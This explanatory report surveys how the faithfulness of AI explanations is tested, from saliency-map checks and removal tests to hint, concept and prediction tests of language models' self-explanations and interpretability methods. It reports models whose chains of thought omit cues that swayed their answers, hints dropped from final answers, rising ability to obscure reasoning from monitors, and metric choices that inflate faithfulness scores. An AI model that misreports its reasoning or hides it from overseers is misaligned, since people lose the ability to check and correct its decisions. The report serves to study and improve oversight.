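Researchers scrambled the networks layer by layer, starting nearest the output. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the test because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was scrambled. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed. The plain gradient measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would move the score, and GradCAM works from one of the network's later layers.

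In a second version of the check, the researchers scrambled the training labels instead. They trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the random labels, but the networks did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if the network had used its shape to recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that looked the same after such a shuffle could not have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

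Looking at the maps was a poor way to tell which methods had failed. With a popular method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled many of the network's layers. Yet which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it had changed almost at once, and a ranking of the pixels that took this into account was unrelated to the original. The method multiplies its results by something close to the pixel values, so the picture shows through whatever the network does. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp boundaries in a picture without using a model, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps.

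The check can expose a bad method, but passing it is only weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that ranked the factors in exactly the wrong order would also pass, because its maps would change after scrambling. Failing is not quite conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. A supplier's statement that its method "passes the sanity checks" is therefore most informative when the method was tested on the same kind of model and data as the supplier's product uses.

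### Inputs unlike the training data

When deleting key words from a film review lowers a model's score, those words may have mattered to the model, or the score may have fallen because the model was trained on whole reviews and may never have processed such damaged text. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) is the usual source for this objection to removal tests.

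Hsia and colleagues showed how far this can distort the scores. They added a detector to models that classify film reviews. The detector identified whether an input was a whole review, only the highlighted words, or a review with the highlighted words missing. The combined system normally gave the original model's answer for whole reviews, but it set its confidence in that answer to zero when the highlighted words were missing and to 100% when it received only those words.

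For explanations based on attention weights, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same. Even for randomly chosen words, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38, the best score any method achieved with the unmodified model. The high scores accurately reflected how the combined system treated altered reviews but were unrelated to how it treated real ones.

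#### Retraining the model

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* proposes a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the features the explanation marks as important from all the training and test data, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on incomplete inputs, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs.

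But the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining, as Hsia and colleagues point out. It can also learn to use features that the original did not use. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, as the ROAR paper notes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation in one refused applicant's letter was faithful.

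#### Defending the original test

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, begin by defending removal tests against the usual form of the objection. They argue that, for one fixed model, the score unambiguously fell because part of the input was replaced. A model trained on incomplete inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

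They still think the strange inputs are a problem, but for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. For example, a model might learn to classify single words as positive or negative. To test an explanation, a researcher replaces the word with a blank marker. Because no blank appeared in training, the model's score for it depends on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. Those accidents then affect every explanation that compares a word with the blank.

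Hase and colleagues' solution is to include incomplete inputs in the original training, by adding a copy of each training example with most of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words. For explanations found by trying random selections and keeping the best, comprehensiveness was as much as 24 points lower (out of 100) than with ordinary training. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that strange inputs make high scores easier to get, though some of the gap could also come from the two kinds of model relying on different words. Only the developer can use this remedy, and only before the model goes into service.

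#### Making smaller or fairer changes

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and makes the altered inputs less odd. *F-Fidelity* (2024) describes a test that does this by removing small, randomly chosen portions of the input instead of a whole explanation at once. The test may miss factors that can substitute for each other, such as "superb" and "delightful" in the same review. For images, however, Yeh and colleagues argue that deleting scattered pixels removes hardly any information, because the missing values can be inferred from neighbouring pixels. They delete whole squares instead.

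*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that a removal test on current text-generating models can penalise an attribution method unfairly, because some methods lead the tester to remove more information than others. It corrects the scores for the loss expected in each case.

#### Insisting on realistic inputs

The tester could also fill the gaps only with values that fit the rest of the input. For example, an applicant with a very short credit history would get an age that is plausible for that history. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that this method can give credit to factors the model doesn't use. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). Shapley values based on realistic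 inputs still gave BMI some of the credit, because it is correlated with factors that the model did use. Shapley values calculated by replacing each factor independently, even where this produced implausible people, gave BMI no credit.

The second attribution is the faithful one, because the model had no access to BMI. The first can still be useful for other purposes, such as detecting when a lender's model indirectly tracks a protected characteristic that the lender left out.

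Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of attribution on a model of loan defaults, one that allows implausible combinations of factors and one that keeps inputs realistic. For each applicant, they reset up to ten factors to the average, one by one, in the order of importance each attribution gave. The predicted risk of default fell much faster using the attribution that allowed implausible combinations. They conclude that someone who wants to know why a particular model refused a loan should accept such combinations, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a disease should prefer realistic inputs.

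Their loan model was a logistic regression, which weighs each factor separately and so behaves predictably even on strange inputs, but a large neural network might not. The objection is therefore strongest when a test removes much of the text or image given to a complex model. It is weakest when a test changes one entry in a form, because an application with a different utilisation figure is still an ordinary application.

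### Why the tests disagree

Attribution methods disagree with one another as well as with the tests. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. When two methods explained the same prediction, the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they put the factors in the same order. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a factor to be absent, and that different assumptions can produce different rankings. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices with each published attribution.

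Shanklin and colleagues prove that three tests, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same output. In their example, a model with four on-or-off factors scores 20 when all of them are on. One attribution predicts exactly how far the score falls when any single factor is turned off, so its infidelity is 0, but its top two factors alone preserve only 1 of the 20 points. A second attribution has the best sufficiency, with a loss of 13, and a third has the best comprehensiveness, at 19. A developer could therefore make any of the three look best by choosing which test to use.

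The researchers rewrote eight published tests in a common form and found that the tests differ in what the explanation is taken to mean, which comparisons are made, and how the results are combined.

The credit example shows most clearly how the tests differ over what an explanation claims. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depended on the listed reasons, while sufficiency tests whether those reasons were enough to produce it. Infidelity tests an attribution as a set of forecasts. The same response can also count differently from one test to another. If removing a factor pushes the score up, the explanation does worse on comprehensiveness but better on a measure called the prediction gap, which counts changes in either direction.

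Comprehensiveness removes all the named factors together, whereas a related test removes them in order of rank and averages the resulting falls in the model's output. Most tests average their results, but faithfulness correlation checks whether larger attributions go with larger changes in the output. If every attribution were exactly twice its correct value, the explanation would get a perfect score on that test but a poor infidelity score.

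Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests define different quantities, so they would disagree even if everyone measured perfectly. The credit table supports this argument, since every figure in it is exact and the disagreement can't come from measurement error. On their account, an explanation is faithful only if its claim about the model is accurate, but a bare list of factors leaves that claim unspecified. The claim depends on what the explanation is for, so whoever chooses a test has to justify it by that use.

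Shanklin and colleagues test this, partly on legal grounds, on the letters that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value, measured against the profile of an approved applicant. The choice of profile matters because a middling credit history looks like a serious fault when compared with an outstanding applicant's, but may not when compared with that of someone who only just qualified. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a strong profile, at the 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the approval line, because the letter should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying.

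They reach no such verdict on how to treat factors that act together. Splitting the 4 points between history and utilisation avoids counting them twice. But a letter that names only the missed payment and the inquiries gives the applicant no reason to check the utilisation figure, even if it was a clerical error. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone solves that problem, but it fails when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both. Correcting one fault leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither any weight.

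The account narrows the choice of test but doesn't always settle it. Using it to choose a test is still better than reporting whichever score looks best, as long as the supplier commits to a test and gives its reasons before seeing the results. Otherwise the supplier could run all eight tests and then find a reason to prefer the one with the best score.

The eight tests also share a limit, because they use only the model's scores for different inputs. They can show which factors an output depended on, but not the steps by which the model got from those factors to the output. Two models that gave identical scores for every input would get identical test results, even if only one of them added numbers by carrying the 1. Checking the steps requires intervening on the model's internal states. The limit matters less for a refusal letter, which only has to name the right factors, than for a language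 model's account of its own reasoning, which usually describes steps.

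## Can a language model's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

Non-technical reviewers see self-explanations more often than any other kind of explanation, because anyone can get one by asking a language model "why?". The reply usually reads well, but that is no evidence that it is faithful. Developers train language models to give good answers and to write text that people find clear and helpful, and a model can do both without describing its own computation correctly. For example, one model said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1, when it had actually computed the sum another way.

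*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons to doubt a model's account of its reasoning. It argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process ran. Models also tend to agree with their users, so an explanation may simply fit what the reader already believes.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, had a language model explain the choices of three programs trained to play a video game, and scored the explanations for fluency and faithfulness. They measured faithfulness by deriving predictions from each explanation, running the program and counting how many came true. Without any checking, the explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness. Having the language model reflect on its own draft raised faithfulness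 only to 0.18. When the system split the draft into separate claims and tested the doubtful ones on the program, faithfulness reached 0.46 and fluency was 0.97. A reader going by fluency therefore could not have told the better explanations from the worse ones. The language model was explaining other programs, so the experiment doesn't show what a model can report about itself.

Some self-explanations are easy to check. If a model states what change to the input would have changed its answer, a tester can make that change and ask again. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested models of various sizes this way and found that the stated change did not always change the answer. Most accounts are vaguer, and researchers have developed several other ways to test them.

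### Planting a hint

In the hint test, a researcher adds a cue that sways the model's answer and checks whether the model's account mentions it. Turpin and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2023, found that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert systematically swayed models whose written reasoning never mentioned the cues.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a recent version on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

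1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, for instance a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer switches to the hinted option, the run counts as influenced. Young sets all other runs aside.
4. Another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it presents the answer as depending on the hint.

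The score is the share of influenced runs that pass the fourth step. It was 69.7% across 10,276 influenced runs and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% for individual models. The score also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged a hint about unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5%.

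In an earlier experiment with the same six kinds of hint, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was much higher, at 74.8%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more generous definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the difference. Hint-test scores depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so figures from different studies can't be compared directly.

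The choice of judge alone can change the result. Young also used a second scoring method, which passed any chain of thought containing a telltale phrase and sent only the rest to a panel of language models. On the professor hint, this method passed 97.3% of the runs, compared with 53.9% for the stricter judge. A chain of thought can mention the professor, set out some chemistry and arrive at the professor's answer without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason. The mention might satisfy someone looking for anything suspicious, but not someone who wants to know why the model chose C.

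Chance may also lower the scores. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Young used settings that reduce this variation but ran each version of the question only once. An answer that switched to the hinted option by chance would count as an unacknowledged influence. This could matter most for the earlier-conversation hint. Only 650 of roughly 6,000 answers switched with that hint, so chance switches could make up a larger share of them.

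Failing a planted-hint test is more informative than passing it. If the hint changed the model's answer but the model's account gives other reasons, the account has left out something decisive. If the account mentions the hint, this shows only that the model reported one conspicuous cue. It may have left out others that the testers didn't plant.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that models follow planted cues less often as they improve, which leaves the test with fewer cases to score. The paper quotes Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness. The models Young tested did not yet have this problem, since they switched their answers to the hinted option in 20% to 45% of runs on average.

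### Changing the reasoning

A chain of thought can be unfaithful in ways that tests that use hints won't expose. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three. The text may justify an answer the model had already settled on. The model may need to write the text to reach the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or the choice and order of words may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see.

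The hint test looks for the first problem. To test for the others, researchers alter the chain of thought and let the model finish from there. If the answer stays the same after they cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, it didn't depend on that part of the text. If rewording the text without changing its meaning makes the model's answers worse, they depended partly on the exact wording. Lanham and colleagues made changes like these to the reasoning of Claude models in 2023 and found that how much the answer depended on the text varied considerably from task to task. When cutting the chain of thought changes the answer, the model needed the missing text to reach its original answer, but that text may still describe the computation wrongly.

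### Comparing the concepts

A tester can also change a detail already in the question instead of planting a cue. In *Walk the Talk*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits but never gender.

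Their concept test does this systematically. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and writes new versions in which one concept is missing or different. The model under test answers every version 50 times. The researchers then calculate:

- effect of a concept = average over the new versions of D(answers to the new version ‖ answers to the original)
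- mention rate = share of explanations that present the concept as an influence
- faithfulness = correlation between effect and mention rate across the concepts

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model gives each answer in the same proportion in both versions and grows as the proportions become more different. A faithfulness score of 1 means the mention rates rise exactly in step with the effects. Because a single question has few concepts, the researchers use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

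On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the same models scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The uncertainty is too large to rank the models, since GPT-3.5's score of 0.75 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1. The models are also old. The individual cases are more useful than the scores because they show which concept the explanations left out.

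Matton and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was "generally incompetent". The model almost always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help with the measurements. Wealth had by far the largest effect on its answers (0.64), yet none of its explanations mentioned wealth. The researchers suspect that safety training had taught the model not to choose between people whose social status is given. Such training is reasonable, but the model's explanations still gave the wrong reason for its answers.

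In one medical case, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, refuses food and insists that she is fat. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect. A doctor might still find those explanations sensible.

A good overall score can conceal a serious omission. On the bake-sale question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, although only 2% of its explanations mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.28 on its answers. This is the omission a reviewer would most want to know about. The correlation was still high because the explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had a strong effect (0.37), and left out a third concept whose omission was harmless.

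The test also depends on edits that change only the concept being tested. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the second language model sometimes makes mistakes and that the method can fail when two concepts are closely linked. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a single comma can change a language model's answer. Asking 50 times averages out chance, but not the effect of the new phrasing each edit introduces.

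### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues start from the premise that if an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help the reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers call this prediction test counterfactual simulatability.

Researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. Six described people, and the models had to decide, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, whether an employee would soon leave, or whether someone earned more than $50,000. The seventh posed dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The researchers matched each question with a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differed in no more than two features. This gave them 7,000 pairs of realistic cases without using a language model to invent any.

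Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the first question, the model's answer and the second question, and predicted the model's second answer. It did this once without the model's explanation and once with it. The researchers report both the plain gain in accuracy and a normalised version:

- gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it
- normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

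If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 percentage points. The normalised gain is a third, because the explanation removed a third of the errors.

All 18 models' explanations helped. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% when normalised. The normalised gain also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Models don't always answer consistently, which made some of the remaining errors unavoidable, but not most of them. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect observer could have reached an estimated 77.8%, whereas the model's explanations produced 35.6%.

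Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, including 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would take no active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

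Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations produced a normalised gain of 35.9%. The replacements, which were based only on the question and the answer, produced 31.7%, nearly nine tenths as much.

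The test has other limits. All the main questions had two possible answers and came from tidy tables of features, and the models had no obvious reason to misreport how they decided. The observers were language models, so people might gain less from the explanations. Mayne and colleagues also acknowledge that an average gain offers little assurance where a single misleading account could do serious harm.

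### Where the results conflict

| Test | What the tester does | What the account should do | Results | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Adds a cue that changes the answer | Mention the cue | 25% to 90% of influenced answers, by model and study | Influences nobody planted |
| Concept | Removes or changes one concept at a time | Name the concepts that move the answer | Correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 | One serious omission among accurate mentions |
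| Prediction | Moves to a similar case | Help an observer foresee the new answer | 11% to 36.5% of errors removed | Factors that rarely differ between the cases |

The pessimistic view is that models routinely leave out what decided their answers, and the favourable view is that their accounts carry real information about how they decide. Both can be true of the same account. Suppose a model refuses a loan only when an applicant has high debts and lives in a certain district. It refuses one such applicant and explains that the debts were too high. Of ten similar applicants, five have lower debts and get the loan, two have the same debts but live elsewhere and also get it, and three differ only in trivial ways and are refused. A reviewer relying on the explanation would predict eight of these decisions correctly, but would wrongly expect the two applicants living elsewhere to be refused, because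 the explanation omits the district.

An observer who saw only the refusal might expect all ten to fail and be right about three. With the explanation, the observer would be right about eight. That is a normalised gain of 71%, about twice the best overall score of any model that Mayne and colleagues tested. But the explanation leaves out the district, without which the model would have approved the loan. The explanation would therefore fail a concept test on the point an anti-discrimination lawyer cares about.

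Conversely, the explanation "I went with the professor's opinion" passes the hint test but gives an observer almost no help with the next question, which doesn't mention a professor.

The prediction results are somewhat encouraging for a reviewer who needs a rough idea of how a model treats similar cases, but not for a judge who needs to know that race played no part in a decision. A model's account can leave out a factor that influenced its answer, as both other tests have shown.

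Some results do conflict. The two hint-test figures for DeepSeek-R1, 39% and 74.8%, are supposed to measure the same thing, and Young's explanations for the gap haven't been tested. Researchers also disagree about self-knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider genuine introspection unlikely, while Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for self-explanations even in the Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning that they could consult. That result suggests a model is better placed than an outsider to explain its answers, but the advantage doesn't require introspection. If a model associates chest pain with heart disease, that association will shape both its diagnosis and whatever it writes about diagnosis, even if the model doesn't monitor how it reached the diagnosis.

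### Useful without being faithful?

Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that researchers should also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. They present actionability as a complement to faithfulness and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

Not all of their own proposals fit that rule. In one, a model sets out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the decision to the doctor. They say people should treat such text as arguments to evaluate rather than as a faithful account of the model's reasoning. The doctor can safely act on it without knowing whether it is faithful, because the doctor can check the evidence against the patient. The refused loan applicant, however, wants to know what the model did, which even a good argument about creditworthiness would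 not show. The rule therefore holds for explanations that people use to understand, contest or correct a model's decision, but not for arguments they can assess on their merits.

Another proposal is to have a language model translate the output of a tested explanation method into plain language. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that the translation may omit or invent causes, and call for a step to verify it. The results from Kim and colleagues support adding this step, since faithfulness in that experiment improved substantially only when the system tested claims on the program itself.

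### What developers report and what users see

AI companies publish a report on the abilities and risks of each major model, called a system card. Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed up to mid-October 2026, and found that none reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's recent cards include a score for unfaithful thinking, which shows that it still occurs but is less common in the company's more powerful models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, indicates that the model's chain of thought is less faithful in some scenarios than that of an earlier model. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness results in its safety reports. The companies that do report them use different tests, so their results can't be compared.

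Controllability is a model's ability to reshape or obscure its chain of thought when it has reason to. According to the news site Forkast, it rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra. Davies and Bearman explain that a model probably needs this ability in order to disguise its reasoning deliberately, but may have it without using it. OpenAI notes that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Even so, a readable chain of thought is weaker evidence of how a model reasoned if the model can control what it writes there.

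Most users never see a model's full chain of thought, since companies often show a summary and withhold the original. Davies and Bearman write that a developer might do so because competitors could use the full text to train their own models, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The summary may misrepresent the chain of thought, which may itself misrepresent the model's computation, so a good faithfulness score for the full text doesn't apply to the summary.

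In Young's experiment, models often mentioned the hint in their reasoning but left it out of the text a user reads. By a rough keyword count, they mentioned it in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select one answer and did not ask them to explain it. They may just have been brief, though a reader who saw only the final answer would have missed the hint either way.

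Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders, such as independent evaluators and accredited researchers, access to the raw text of a model's reasoning. They also describe an OpenAI report on misbehaving AI agents that printed passages of this reasoning beside "plain-language interpretations", presumably because the originals were hard to follow. Printing both at least lets a patient reader check the interpretation against the original.

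## Do explanations read from a model's internals settle the question?

A model's own account can leave out what decided its answer, and tests that change only the input can't show the steps between the input and the answer. Explanations based on a model's activations still need to be checked for truth, though they seem to avoid both problems because they describe the computation without relying on what the model writes about itself. Researchers can check them by intervening on the internal state or by measuring how well another model rebuilds that state from the explanation alone. The second method is easier but tests something different.

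### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The researchers traced the computation and found that components associated with Texas became active at an intermediate step.

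The researchers had drawn the trace from their more readable stand-in for the model, so it was only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it on Claude, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the components associated with California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas components and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Suppressing other groups of components had equally specific effects. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas group, Claude named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the group for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

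This test could have refuted the explanation. If the Texas components had been a by-product and the model had gone straight from Dallas to Austin, swapping them would have left the answer unchanged. The researchers also labelled the components before measuring effects, so they couldn't rename the "Texas" group afterwards to fit the result. But the test doesn't show that Texas was the only route. Lindsey and colleagues found that a shortcut operated alongside the two-step reasoning, so "It worked out that Dallas is in Texas" is faithful but incomplete.

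To use this method, researchers have to train the stand-in, then label and group its components by hand for each prompt, often without a satisfying result. Šekrst and Geld point out that people use a commercial model billions of times a day, so nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of its outputs this way.

The components that the researchers switch on and off also belong to the stand-in. According to *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion paper on method, these components only approximate the parts of the original model that they replace, so one labelled "Texas" may have no exact counterpart in Claude. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that some chains of steps in a trace may not exist in the original. They therefore give most weight to effects on the original model's answers, such as Claude answering "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld agree that this reduces the problem, because a misleading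 stand-in would tend to predict effects that failed to appear.

### Turning an activation into English and back

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are meant to produce explanations without so much manual work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the same language model:

1. The first copy stays unchanged and reads some text. The researchers record its activation at one point in the text, from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
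2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives this list of numbers in the place where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and produces a new list of numbers.
4. Training adjusts both the verbaliser and the reconstructor to bring the new list closer to the original, and this closeness is the score.

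Because the score doesn't reward readable English, the text in some early experiments became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbaliser and the reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read each passage. A penalty later discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from that style. These two measures make the descriptions fluent, so their fluency is not evidence that they are faithful.

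The researchers report the score as the share of variance recovered:

- variance recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A reconstruction that scores 0 is no better than guessing the average, and one that scores 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the reconstruction eliminated 70% of the error left by guessing the average, not that 70% of the description is true.

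Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some descriptions by editing them and checking whether the model's output changed. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting lists of numbers to the model's activation at the line break. The model then wrote, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

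This worked about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement did work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

Pushing a model towards "mouse" might make it write "mouse" whatever the original state was doing. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference as before, the model gave odd numbers more often, although they had not mentioned odd numbers in the edit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn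 that the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle and that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

### Invented details

The descriptions of the couplet also included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common, and about as frequent throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description might correctly identify the dynasty but name a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, quote Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6. Claims about a theme held up 64% of the time, claims about a named person or thing 28%, and claims about a detail 24%.

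Anthropic also released four autoencoders for smaller, openly available models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the autoencoders' descriptions against the source texts and found that 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The descriptions were still informative. A language model that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

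A description can therefore get most details wrong and still identify the text the model was reading. Reconstruction seems to depend on little more than the general subject. Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from one of the released autoencoders with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse, though that figure is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected the score, but masking its content words lowered the score sharply.

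Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder on summaries that they had asked Claude to fill with falsehoods. It recovered 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for one trained in the normal way, even though 99.3% of its claims about the text were wrong. They used a small, fairly old model, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones, but the result shows that a good reconstruction score does not guarantee a true description.

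Training can reduce false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used another language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones for a short period at the end of training, and accuracy rose substantially. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The method also works only on claims that someone can check against the text.

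### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's main objection would apply even if the descriptions contained no invented details. They imagine a description with two parts. The first identifies a state as one that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second interprets that state as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may give the reconstructor everything it needs. If someone deleted the second part, or replaced it with the claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording altered the rebuilt list of numbers. The new claim would not lower the score just by being false.

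Suppressing the state could show which explanation is right. If the state softens bad news, the model should deliver bad news more bluntly without it. If the state estimates social class, suppressing it should change how the model treats richer and poorer readers.

Šekrst and Geld apply the same distinction to the Dallas example. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, so they would score equally if the reconstructor recovered only Texas. But only the first phrase indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

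In the rabbit experiment, changing a word in the description changed what the model wrote, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word picked out a different state, and that the researchers learned what this state did by steering the model and reading its output, not from the reconstruction score. This reply is convincing, but it also shows that the objection applies only to treating the score as proof. Researchers can still use the reconstructor for interventions that take less effort. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the claim about a state's role and checking whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score never supported the claim, and if it does, researchers can use the difference to steer the model and test the claim.

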